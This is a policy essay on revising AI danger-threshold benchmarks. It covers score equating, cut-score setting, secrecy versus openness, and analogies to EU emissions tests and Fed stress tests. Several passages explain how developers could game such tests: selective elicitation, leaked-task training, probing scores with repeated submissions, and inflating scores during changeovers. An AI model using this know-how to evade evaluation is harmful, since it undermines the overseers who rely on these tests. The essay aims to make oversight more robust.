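Even a perfect conversion leaves uncertainty about any model that scores near the cutoff. The tasks in a test are a sample of all the tasks it could have included, and a different sample would have produced a different score. If a model succeeds at a proportion *p* of such tasks and the test has *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 60% on 50 tasks, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 6.9 percentage points. Quadrupling the test to 200 tasks would halve the error to about 3.5 points. Running the same 50 tasks again reduces the error from chance variation in the model's attempts, but not the error from the choice of tasks.

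A model whose true success rate is exactly 60% would therefore score below 60% on about 44% of such tests. To catch it reliably, an administrator needs a band around the cutoff where the score alone does not clear a model. If safeguards apply from 25 correct answers out of 50 instead of 30, the chance of missing the model drops from 44% to about 6%. False alarms would also increase, since a model with a true rate of 50% would trigger safeguards 56% of the time instead of 10%. Whether the lower cutoff is better depends on how much worse it is to clear a dangerous model than to delay a safe one.

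The administrator can also use the band to decide which models need more testing. For instance, a model that scores 55% would take another 150 tasks, while a model that scores 20% would not.

The conversion has its own error, which widens the band. If this error is independent of the sampling error, the squares of the two add. With a sampling error of 6.9 points and a conversion error of 3 points, the combined error is √(6.9² + 3²), or about 7.5 points.

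### When equating fails

According to Albano, equating requires that the test versions measure the same ability with equal reliability, that the score conversion be symmetric and hold for different groups of test-takers, and that the results be equitable. Equity usually means that no test-taker has a reason to prefer one version.

A new version that is much shorter can fail both the reliability and equity requirements. A model with a true success rate of 70% has about a 5% chance of scoring below 60% on a 50-task test and about a 15% chance on a 10-task test. If a score below 60% permits release, the model's developer would prefer the short test, even if both were equally hard on average.

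If the new version measures a different ability, no formula can make its scores equivalent to the old ones. For example, the old test might cover finding flaws in source code, and the new one moving through a company's network unnoticed. Five reference models might rank the same on both, but the next model could be excellent at one and poor at the other. Albano reserves "equating" for versions built to the same specifications and uses "linking" for others, where the linked scores are similar but not interchangeable. Many revisions of AI tests add longer tasks or new kinds of task, so converting scores between those versions would count only as linking.

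One check is to calculate the conversion separately for different groups, such as each company's models, and compare the results. Based on earlier studies, ACT, an American testing organisation, assumed that the choice of test-takers may matter little if the tests are very similar and the anchor is representative. If the results differ by company, the two versions probably measure different skills.

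Equating also fails when all the reference models score far below the cutoff. Suppose three weak models scored 10, 15 and 20 on the old version and 1, 2 and 3 on the new one. The linear formula converts an old cutoff of 60 to 11. If the best of the three had scored 5 instead of 3 on the new version, the formula would convert 60 to 21. A two-point change in one weak model's score nearly doubles the new cutoff because the formula extends a line far beyond the data. An administrator therefore needs reference models on both sides of the cutoff.

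The third failure happens when models have trained on one version of the test. If leaked tasks had raised all five old scores by ten points, the right cutoff for the new version would be 48.3, so 39.7 would be too strict. If the new tasks had leaked instead and raised the new scores by ten points, the formula would give 49.7 instead of the correct 39.7, and the test would be too lenient for every later model. So a developer that wants a lenient danger test benefits from high scores on the new version during the changeover, even though it will want low scores afterwards.

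### Putting many tests on one scale

If no model has taken both versions of a test, results on other tests can sometimes link them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used such links to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI applies the same method to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the study and has its own models on the scale.

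The researchers gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for its time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. The researchers then fitted these values to 1,324 published scores.

To move a cutoff with this formula, an administrator would find the capability that corresponds to it on the old test, then calculate the score that the same capability produces on the new one. Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 2.0, the new one has a difficulty of 2.6, and both have a slope of 2. A cutoff of 60% on the old test corresponds to a capability of about 2.2, which gives a cutoff of 31% on the new test.

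Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. In the example, estimating the new test's difficulty at 2.9 instead of 2.6 would lower the new cutoff from 31% to 20%. This error is large, though it is the safer one to make because it makes the test stricter.

The single scale also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. If an old cyber test depends heavily on coding and its replacement does not, a company whose models are strong coders could reach the old cutoff and miss the new one. Many of the scores came from outside sources that tested different models in different harnesses. That may be acceptable for studying trends, the scale's original purpose,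 but it is risky for a release decision about one model.

Their method uses each model's average score on a benchmark. Item response theory, which educational testers have used for decades, works with individual questions instead. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applies a version with four values for each item:

- its difficulty
- how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones
- how often a model gets it right by guessing
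- its feasibility, the highest success rate that even a very strong model can reach.

A task whose grader rejects every answer, like those in the earlier worked example, would have a feasibility of zero.

Once the tasks from both versions are on one scale, the administrator can find the ability that gives an expected score of 60% on the old set, then add up the chances that a model with that ability would pass each task in the new set. The sum is the new cutoff. A teaching module from NCME (2025) covers this procedure, which testers call true-score equating. The procedure suits a test whose administrator often repairs or removes a few tasks, since the administrator can recalculate the cutoff for whatever set remains.

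This method needs a lot of data. Fifty tasks with four unknown values each make 200 unknowns, and five models attempting each task once supply only 250 right-or-wrong results. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses probabilities as well as right-or-wrong responses, which might extract more information from a small number of models. Another open problem is whether a task's values stay the same for every group of models and in every form of the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) studies this question for tests in several languages.

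### How Europe changed its car-emissions test

The EU has converted a legal limit in this way, and the industry it regulated stood to gain from the result. Until 2017, carmakers measured carbon dioxide emissions with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test designed in the 1970s. By 2017, cars emitted almost 40% more on the road than in the test, according to *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a longer, more dynamic driving cycle and more realistic vehicle weights.

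The same car emits more in the new test, so the limits had to rise too. Öko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* describes the guiding principle as "comparable stringency", which means carmakers should need about as much effort to comply as before. This principle reflects the second aim, keeping the same results. It was a promise to the industry, and it preserved any leniency in the old limits.

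From 2017 to 2020, every new car received a carbon dioxide figure from both the old test (NEDC) and the new one (WLTP), although the old figure could come from a computer simulation. The European Commission then converted each carmaker's limit separately. It divided the average WLTP figure for the carmaker's 2020 registrations by their average NEDC figure, and multiplied the carmaker's old limit by that ratio. The limit for the whole EU fleet was 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre.

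The weakness was in the WLTP figures. The official value a carmaker declared for each type of car could not be lower than the laboratory measurement, but the rules set no maximum. In 2020 the old test still determined whether a company met its limit, so a high WLTP figure did not count against the company that year, and it raised the company's limit for 2021 to 2024.

Two carmakers might sell identical cars, which emit 100 grams in the old test and 116 in the new one. The first declares 2% more than it measured in the new test, and the second declares 6% more. If both had an old limit of 95 grams, the first gets a new limit of 112.4 grams and the second gets 116.8. From 2021 the second can declare values close to its measurements, and it has 4.4 grams more room than its competitor even though their cars emit the same amount.

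Companies did differ by about this much. Suarez and colleagues found that declared values in 2020 exceeded measured ones by 4.8% on average. The gap was below 2% for Kia and Hyundai and above 6% for Seat. For the whole fleet, excluding electric cars, the ratio of new to old figures was 1.211 with declared values and 1.157 with measured ones. Applying these ratios to the 95-gram limit gives about 115 and 110 grams.

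The inflation may not all have been deliberate. Suarez and colleagues note that a company may declare a high value to make sure its cars pass later production checks. But BVRLA, a British vehicle-leasing association, reports in *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* that declared values were typically about 4% below measured ones under the old test, where a low figure helped carmakers. Caution alone would probably have pushed declared values above measured ones on both tests. BVRLA adds that the Joint Research Centre had some evidence that companies set up test vehicles so that even the measured values were high. Carmakers denied manipulating the figures.

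The Commission noticed the problem in 2018, before the 2020 figures were collected. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, quotes its warning that the targets for 2025 and 2030 would be "substantially weakened", because the EU had planned to define them as percentage cuts from the 2021 level. In December 2018 the Commission revised the procedure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2042* required van makers to report their measured values for 2020 along with the declared ones, and a parallel rule covered cars. The EU then used the measured values to calculate the targets from 2025 onwards. For cars, the 2021 starting point was 110.1 grams, and a 15% cut gave a 2025 target of 93.6. The limits for 2021 to 2024 still used the declared values, so they remained easier to meet.

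Outsiders could not easily have caught the problem. *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values*, a paper from the ICCT, a transport emissions research organisation, criticised the public databases for not separating measured values from declared ones.

An AI developer that reports its own scores during a changeover has the same opportunity. It can use strong elicitation on the new version and weak elicitation on the old one, which makes the new version look easy and raises the cutoff. The administrator should therefore run both versions itself, on models that the developer finished before it knew of the change, and use one conversion for all companies. A separate conversion for each company would reward whichever inflated its scores most. (ISDA chose a five-year median for LIBOR's spread partly for the same reason.)

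### Setting a new cutoff by expert judgement

When no valid conversion exists, the administrator has to set a new cutoff. The most familiar way to do this in education is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, by Zieky and Perie, explains it step by step.

A panel first defines a borderline test-taker, someone who only just belongs in the higher category. For an AI test, this would be the weakest model that should still trigger safeguards. Each judge then estimates the probability that the borderline test-taker would succeed at each task. The judges discuss their estimates, with those who gave the highest and lowest explaining their reasons, and then everyone may revise their estimates. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score the judge expects from the borderline test-taker.

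Suppose a judge gives a borderline model a 90% chance on each of ten easy tasks, 60% on each of twenty medium ones and 25% on each of twenty hard ones. The model's expected score is 9 + 12 + 5 = 26 out of 50, or 52%. If five judges' estimates are 22, 25, 26, 28 and 39, the average is 28, or 56%, but the median is 26, or 52%. The administrator should choose between the average and the median before seeing the estimates.

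Zieky and Perie report that research suggests using 10 to 15 judges, and they recommend showing the panel how real test-takers performed as a check on its guesses. They say there is no "true" cutoff for a panel to discover. A cutoff expresses the judges' opinions, so different panels will set different ones. Those who adopt the panel's provisional cutoff can then adjust it to make the more harmful error less likely, whether that is passing someone who deserves to fail or failing someone who deserves to pass. For a pilot's licence, for example, the first error is clearly worse.

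The method is harder to apply to AI. Teachers know from experience what a borderline pupil finds difficult, but models can solve problems that experts can't and then fail at simple ones, so judges have much less basis for estimating what a borderline model can do. Zieky and Perie also warn that questions look easier to judges who have seen the answers. On a danger test, that would lead the panel to overestimate the borderline model's score and set the cutoff too high.

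Another method in their guide, the borderline group method, avoids these guesses. Judges who don't know the scores identify actual test-takers whose skills seem borderline, and the cutoff is their median score. An AI panel could read records of what each model did in a realistic exercise, such as a simulated attack on a hospital network, and pick out the models that came close to causing serious damage. Finding enough of these models would be difficult, and a few from two or three companies would make a poor sample.

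### Evidence that scores predict harm

All these judgements would be easier with data on how much harm models at each score cause. Researchers could compare NEDC results with emissions on the road because people were driving cars that had passed the test. There is very little comparable evidence for AI, and some of the obstacles to collecting it will be hard to overcome.

Serious harm is rare, so its absence proves little. If developers release 20 models that score just below a cutoff and none causes a disaster, the true risk of disaster could still be as high as 14% per model, at the 95% confidence level. The cutoff also distorts the data, because models above it have safeguards. If those models cause no harm, the safeguards may have worked, or the models may never have been dangerous. Few people evaluate models after release, as Gasser et al. pointed out.

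Controlled experiments can fill part of the gap. Researchers can give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a harmless version of a dangerous task. Repeating this with models at several scores can show the score at which the help becomes substantial. But these experiments are slow and expensive, and they measure success at a stand-in task, so somebody still has to judge how the results relate to real attacks. For now, a cutoff meant to mark a level of danger is mostly an expert opinion expressed as a number, and an administrator that moves it to a new test should describe it that way.

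### Running both versions before the switch

The safest way to change a test begins with the administrator freezing the old version, including its tasks, harness, elicitation, scoring rule and any model used for grading. If it repairs the old version while building the new one, it will have no fixed version to convert from. It also writes down which conversion method it will use and which reference models it will run, including some that score above the cutoff. Otherwise it could try several methods and keep the one that gives the cutoff it prefers.

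Next, it runs every reference model on both versions, in its own facilities and with equal effort on each. It checks whether the models rank in roughly the same order on both, whether the conversion holds for different companies' models, and whether any model does suspiciously well on one version. If these checks fail, it stops converting and convenes a panel to set a new cutoff.

If a developer wants to release a model while both versions of the test are running, the cautious rule is to apply safeguards when the model reaches the cutoff on either one. This produces more false alarms than using one version, but only until the switch. It also means the developer gains nothing by choosing the more favourable version.

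The administrator then publishes the conversion with its margin of error, for example "60 on version 1 corresponds to 39.7 on version 2, give or take 3 points", and lists the reference models whose results would change. METR did much of this when it revised its time horizons. An administrator who needs to preserve a cutoff would also publish the width of the band around the cutoff and the rule for models that score within that band.

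The administrator switches only then, on a stated date, after which the new version alone decides. It should still keep the old version working for a while and run the next few models on both. These models were not used to derive the conversion formula, so their results are the first real test of it. If the next three models score about 70 on the old version, the formula predicts about 48 on the new one. If they score 35 on the new one instead, the cutoff of 39.7 lets through models that the old version would have stopped, and the administrator should lower it.

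## Who should be consulted and what they can be shown

An administrator that has run two versions of a test side by side knows which models will gain or lose safeguards when it switches to the new one, but most of the companies and people affected do not. Whether to consult them first and how much to tell them depend on what help the administrator needs and what a developer could do with the information.

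### Notice, disclosure, expert review and public consultation

Notice means telling people that a change is coming and when it takes effect. A developer with notice can move a launch or retest a model, but it cannot point out a mistake, because notice alone includes neither the reasons for the change nor a way to reply.

Disclosure gives people material to check the change themselves, such as the tasks the administrator removed or the formula it used to convert scores. The administrator can disclose this material to everyone, or to a few people under a confidentiality agreement.

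In an expert review, a small group sees the whole test, including the live tasks, and reports whether it is sound. In a public consultation, the administrator publishes a proposal, invites anyone to comment before it decides, and answers the main points. People the administrator would not have thought to ask can then point out effects it had not considered, but they are unlikely to find a wrong answer in a task they cannot see.

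A few careful experts can find as many faults as a crowd. If each of 50 casual readers has a 5% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Five experts with a 40% chance each do equally well, since 1 − 0.6^5 is also about 92%. Both figures assume that the reviewers work independently and don't tend to miss the same faults. That is doubtful for experts on advanced hacking, many of whom have worked for the same few companies.

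### The people a change affects

A developer usually knows better than anyone how its model behaves in a given test harness, so it can often spot faults there and is a good source of facts about the test. But a developer whose model scores near the cutoff may have to delay a launch, and its interest in the result makes it a poor judge of where the cutoff should be.

Smaller competitors face the same rules but have less access. The companies that Constantin named as reviewers of the draft American framework were all large developers. If such a company were the only one consulted, it could recommend a harness that smaller developers can't afford to run.

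Downstream users, such as a bank that builds a service on somebody else's model, rely on scores they didn't produce. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, call this position "epistemic powerlessness", because these users act on evaluations they cannot audit, contest or reinterpret. Hickok expects many security staff at critical infrastructure companies to be in the same position under the American order. They may have to defend their networks against a model without knowing how it scored.

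Outside researchers can find faults and have no launch to protect, although some of them depend on developers for funding or access to models.

People exposed to harm are the hardest to consult, because nobody knows in advance whose hospital or water supply an attacker will choose. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out that the order creates no enforceable new rights for people harmed by AI. An administrator can consult organisations that represent them, such as patient groups, hospital associations and local utilities. They may be unable to judge a hacking task, but they know how long a hospital can run without its network, and they can say how many delayed launches they would accept to prevent such an outage. The cutoff depends on the ratio between these two harms, so their answer bears directly on where to set it.

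### The case for secrecy

Administrators keep tasks secret mainly to keep them out of training data. Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives this reason for the private test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where it publishes the results of its safety tests. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to deliberately train a model to score high or low.

Some tests contain dangerous knowledge. A grader needs the correct answers to mark a model's responses about making a pathogen more transmissible, and a complete answer key would serve as a manual for doing it. A hacking test built on unpatched flaws would reveal those flaws to anyone who read it.

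According to Hickok, a classified benchmark also stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A foreign intelligence service that saw 40 tasks on office networks and none on industrial equipment could guess that the US knew less about attacks on industrial equipment. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the order partly because the government has knowledge of security threats and access to classified systems that companies lack, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*.

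These are good reasons, but keeping the tasks secret is not enough to protect them. A developer that can submit many versions of a model and receive an exact score each time can gradually learn what raises or lowers the score without seeing a task. The administrator should therefore limit the number of attempts and report results near the cutoff as broad ranges.

### The case for openness

When more people read a test's problems, they find more errors. Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath shows that many faults can survive in a mostly private test, but Epoch found them through its own review, without having to publish the problems. The revision is therefore better evidence for frequent review than for open tasks.

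Openness also gives people who dislike a decision grounds to accept it. Hickok compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where regulators use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Hickok also sees no role in it for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, and no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. She expects American companies to lose customers abroad because of this secrecy, since few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

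The third argument is that officials could use a secret cutoff arbitrarily. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing a model's early users against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware, which reported his warning, noted that the Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic was challenging in court. A secret cutoff would add to the government's power, because an official could see a disfavoured company's score, move the cutoff below it, and claim that it had always been there.

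An administrator can rule out that abuse without revealing the cutoff. Before testing begins, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the document that sets the cutoff. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. In a dispute, a judge or inspector with clearance can hash the document and compare the result with the published hash. The document also needs some random text, or an outsider could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

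The two sides in the American dispute disagree less than they seem to. Hickok does object to a secret threshold, but reports to Congress, a right to contest a designation and records for later review would not expose any live tasks. Neither would answering Conner's questions about the framework. The reasons for classifying the benchmark don't explain why the White House has withheld the framework, which is unclassified. Officials may have other reasons, such as protecting what companies told them in confidence, but those would justify only redacting parts of the document.

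### Protected items with public procedures

Esposito and Zhang turn this distinction into a rule. They separate item-level transparency, which means revealing the live tasks, from procedural transparency, which means revealing who governs the test, how they choose evaluators, how they check for contamination and when they retire saturated items. They want administrators to protect the tasks and publish the procedures. They base this on an equation for how a benchmark's validity changes from one period to the next:

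*B*(next) = [1 − δ(*c*, *z*)] × *B* + *A*(*H*, *I*, *a*).

*B* is again the benchmark's validity, and δ is the fraction of it lost in each period. This fraction rises with *c*, the capability of the best models, and with *z*, the exposure of the tasks to leaks and to training aimed at the test. *A* is the validity that the administrator adds by renewing the benchmark. It rises with *H*, access to highly skilled evaluators; *I*, investment; and *a*, accountability.

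Suppose validity starts at 100, the test loses 10% in each period and renewal adds 10. Validity then stays at 100. If the administrator publishes the tasks and the loss rises to 30%, validity drops to 80, then 66, then 56, and eventually settles near 33. If it keeps the tasks private and improves its procedures so that renewal adds 15, validity climbs towards 150. (All these numbers are invented. Esposito and Zhang give none.)

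They assume that revealing tasks increases *z*, and that both procedural transparency and independence from the tested companies increase *a*. By simple calculus, these assumptions imply that open tasks lower validity while open procedures and independence raise it. The mathematics is sound, but it only restates the assumptions more exactly. Their data on evaluators' pay bear on whether skilled evaluators are scarce, but do not measure how fast any benchmark decays, how much leaks speed this up, or whether accountability improves renewal.

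The equation also leaves out effects that could reverse the results. Outsiders who can see the tasks may report faults, which would add to renewal. In the example with published tasks, validity would stay at 100 if their reports raised renewal from 10 to 30. Publishing procedures is also risky, because a developer that knows exactly how the administrator checks for contamination can design training data to pass the check.

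Renewal in the equation doesn't depend on the capability of the best models either, even though Esposito and Zhang argue elsewhere in the paper that good tasks become more expensive as models improve. If so, a fixed budget would add less validity each year, and a benchmark would decline faster than the equation suggests.

The recommendation is still reasonable, because there is direct evidence that models memorise published problems, and expert reviewers can catch many of the errors that the public would find if the problems weren't secret. Gray Swan already works roughly this way. It keeps its items private but publishes its methodology, a change log, an independence policy and a way to report errors. Outsiders can still help build its tests without seeing the finished versions, because Gray Swan runs public competitions to break a model's safeguards and uses the attacks that participants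 invent. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them.

Government testing may move in the same direction. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

The table applies the distinction to each affected group. It is an inference from these arguments, and no law or standard prescribes it.

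| Group | What the administrator can show them |
|---|---|
| Developers | Their own results, the reasons for a change and some retired tasks |
| Smaller competitors | Whatever general documents the large developers receive, at the same time |
| Downstream users | Which version of the test a model took, and what that version leaves out |
| Outside researchers | The method and statistics, plus live tasks for a few under confidentiality |
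| People exposed to harm | The danger that the test is meant to detect and the errors that the administrator is willing to risk |

### The democratic objection

Branford and Kraft would consider this too narrow. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote that ordinary, well-meant practices can produce oppression. In their account, well-funded laboratories build the models, influence which tests become standard and profit from high scores, while everyone else has to accept the results. Better statistics would not change that arrangement. Branford and Kraft ask regulators to require evaluation that is local, specific to a use and continually repeated, and to provide venues where different groups can debate and contest decisions.

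Branford and Kraft give an example of what secret procedures can hide. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, then used the test to advertise its o3 model. Branford and Kraft say that OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the model's release, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Keeping the tasks private did not protect the test's credibility, because the doubts were about the people who had access to them.

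In a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition, and slightly under half came with no evidence or argument that they measured it. Experts left to themselves, then, often fail to establish what a benchmark measures, and a release decision depends on that.

Esposito and Zhang also want independence from the industry, but they expect good tests to come from a very small group of specialists, whereas Branford and Kraft want a much wider group to decide what counts as good. These positions conflict less if the work is divided. Specialists should judge whether a task's answer is correct, but they have no special authority on choices about values, such as which harms deserve a test and how many safe models to delay in order to stop one dangerous one.

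Local evaluation suits decisions about use better than decisions about release. A hospital can test whether a model is safe for its own patients and repeat the test every year. But a developer releases a model everywhere at once, and local panels might each set a different cutoff for the same hacking test. Branford and Kraft are also wary of participation that only looks democratic. They repeat other researchers' concern that when the public rates or attacks models for free, companies use the results but give the participants no say. An administrator that invites comments and never answers them would deserve the same criticism.

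### The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests

American bank regulators have argued over the same question for years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The tests grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, when uncertainty about losses destroyed confidence in large banks, as Governor Michael Barr recalled in a speech reproduced by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The Fed invents a recession, uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses, and uses the result to set the bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold. Because a bank that does badly must hold more, the test resembles a threshold benchmark more closely than LIBOR does.

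For years the Fed withheld the full models so that banks could not exploit them. Suppose its models predict a 4% loss on one kind of loan and 8% on another, but both would actually lose 6%. A bank that knew this could move $20 billion from the second kind to the first. That would cut its predicted losses by $800 million and shrink its buffer without making it any safer. Barr said that full disclosure would be like "handing out ... the test in advance", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

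The banks complained that their requirements jumped from year to year for reasons they couldn't examine. Banks and business groups announced a lawsuit on 24 December 2024, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, largely agreed with the banks. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that she criticised the programme's limited transparency, its volatility and the lack of any meaningful appeal, and was disappointed that it took a lawsuit to make the Fed act.

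On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its stress-test models, its framework for designing the hypothetical recessions used in the tests, and the recession scenario for 2026. It proposed to publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*) and to consult the public every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Barr (2025) dissented in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, where he predicted that banks would game the test and that it would become an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort".

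In February the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted recession scenarios much like those it had proposed. It also voted to leave the banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate them with models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels. The test went ahead in June, with 32 banks and $708 billion in hypothetical loan losses, but the Federal Reserve (2026) confirmed that the results would not affect that year's capital requirements.

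The comments led to two new provisions, which Bowman described on 18 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results. It expects the changes as a whole to halve the yearly volatility of requirements without materially altering the total, according to a Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Barr, again the dissenter, said the rules would significantly weaken the test.

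Nobody yet knows whether he is right about gaming. The first test with the new models is due in 2027, and banks had little reason to game the 2026 test because it did not affect their buffers. His other warning, that consultation would slow the test down, has already partly come true.

The Fed's solution would be riskier for an AI test. A developer can train on published tasks in days, whereas a bank has to rearrange real loans to exploit a published model, which takes time and leaves records that supervisors can inspect. Averaging would also delay a warning. If a bank's projected losses double, its buffer reflects only half of the increase in the first year. That lower figure may turn out to be right, because a bank's condition can recover, but if one AI model can break into networks, the next one probably can too.

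### Public feedback in the EU

The European Commission would use a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to change the AI Act's thresholds or add benchmarks to it. The Commission normally posts a draft online for four weeks of public comment. It also consults experts from the member states, and the European Parliament and the Council then usually have three months to object. This process suits a change to the compute threshold, which contains nothing secret. If the Commission put a benchmark in a delegated act, it could consult on the benchmark's purpose, administrator and cutoff while leaving the tasks out of the legal text.

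The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice went through a longer process. A first consultation in the summer of 2024 drew almost 430 submissions. Independent experts then wrote three drafts, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The final text appeared in July 2025, more than nine months after drafting began. Because there were several drafts, commenters could see whether their earlier points had changed the text.

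But participation was uneven. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, a deadline that is easier for a company with a legal department to meet than for a small charity. Developers of the largest models also had separate workshops with the drafters, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, criticised as privileged access. An administrator can reduce the problem by publishing a record of its meetings with developers and by paying small organisations for their time.

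### A serious flaw a week before a release

None of these procedures can be completed in seven days. Suppose safeguards are required for any model that solves at least 60% of the 50 tasks in a hacking test. A model has solved 27 tasks, or 54%, and its developer plans to release it in a week without the safeguards. The test's administrator then discovers that a fault in the harness cut the model off early on eight tasks and recorded them as failures. Rerunning these long tasks will take three weeks.

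The model scored 64% on the 42 sound tasks. It needs to pass three of the other eight to reach the cutoff. If those eight are about as hard as the 42, it has about a 97% chance of doing so.

A consultation always needs an interim rule. The Fed's kept the old buffers in force. If the administrator held a full four-week comment period before acting, the model would be on the market for three weeks before the period closed, and if the developer had published the weights, no later decision could recall them. If the administrator asked the developer to wait, it would already have changed the outcome without admitting it.

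Another option is to leave the benchmark unchanged until after the release. This protects the developer from an administrator that invents a last-minute flaw to block a company it dislikes, and it may be the right choice when a flaw is too small to affect the result. Here, though, it would mean clearing a model on a score that the administrator knows is wrong.

The remaining option is a provisional change, which takes effect at once and stays open to comment. Regulators already do this where waiting is dangerous. For example, the US aviation authority can ground a type of aircraft immediately and invite comments afterwards. In this case the administrator would set aside the eight tasks, treat the model as having reached the cutoff, and require safeguards until it had rerun the tasks.

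Suppose a quarter of the models above the cutoff are dangerous, none below it are, and clearing a dangerous model is, as before, 20 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Releasing this model without safeguards then has an expected harm of 0.97 × 0.25 × 20, or about 4.9 units, compared with about 0.8 for delaying it. Delaying is better as long as clearing a dangerous model is more than about three times as bad as delaying a safe one.

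The answer changes when the flaw had made the score too high.

| Response | The flaw made the score too low | The flaw made the score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Consult fully first | The model is released without safeguards before comments close | Safeguards stay for some weeks longer than necessary |
| Change provisionally, then take comments | Safeguards apply now and end if the correction proves wrong | The model is released without safeguards before outsiders have checked the correction |
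| Change nothing | A known error clears the model | A known error keeps safeguards in place |

The administrator should therefore be able to make provisional changes that tighten a test but, as a rule, not ones that loosen it. A developer whose model scored too high can still release it with safeguards while the administrator consults, and the administrator should give the developer a firm date for a decision.

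Emergency powers are easy to overuse, so the provisional route needs conditions. Two experts with no stake in the release should reproduce the fault before the change takes effect. The developer should see the records of its own model's runs and have perhaps 48 hours to reply. On the same day, the public should get a notice that explains the reason for the change and its likely effect but does not reveal the tasks. The change should expire after 30 days unless the administrator has reviewed the comments and confirmed it. The correction should apply to every model tested in the faulty harness, including those already on the market, because if the administrator corrects only one company's score, it will seem to be targeting that company.

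## Who should authorise a change

The administrator in the last example found a fault, designed the correction and applied it within days. If the administrator also decided whether the correction should be kept, nobody would be well placed to notice that it was wrong or that it served the administrator's own interests.

Changing a threshold benchmark involves four roles: proposing the change, maintaining the test, checking the change and approving it. Anyone with a reason to think the test is wrong can propose a change, including a developer whose model is near the cutoff. Maintaining the test takes technical skill and daily access to the tasks. Whoever checks a change needs much of the same skill but should have no stake in the result. Whoever approves it takes responsibility for its effect on releases, which involves a value judgement. Administrators of financial benchmarks separate some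 of this work by having an oversight committee challenge the people who run the benchmark. The four roles are inferred from these different demands, and none of the arrangements below follows this division fully.

A checker's independence depends on who pays it, who appoints it, what evidence it can see and whether it can refuse a change. Weakness in one can cancel strength in the others. A professor with no ties to the industry can check little if she sees only a press release, and an employee who sees every record cannot stop a change if the chief executive can ignore him.

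### How companies amend their frameworks

All twelve companies with published safety frameworks had included terms on updating them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a group of outsiders who own no shares in the company and help choose its directors. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and lists what changed. The officer who proposes changes also interprets the policy and approves releases under it. The Trust can advise against an amendment but cannot block it, and a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*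 doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to approve the company's choice of external reviewers, but they review Risk Reports, not amendments.

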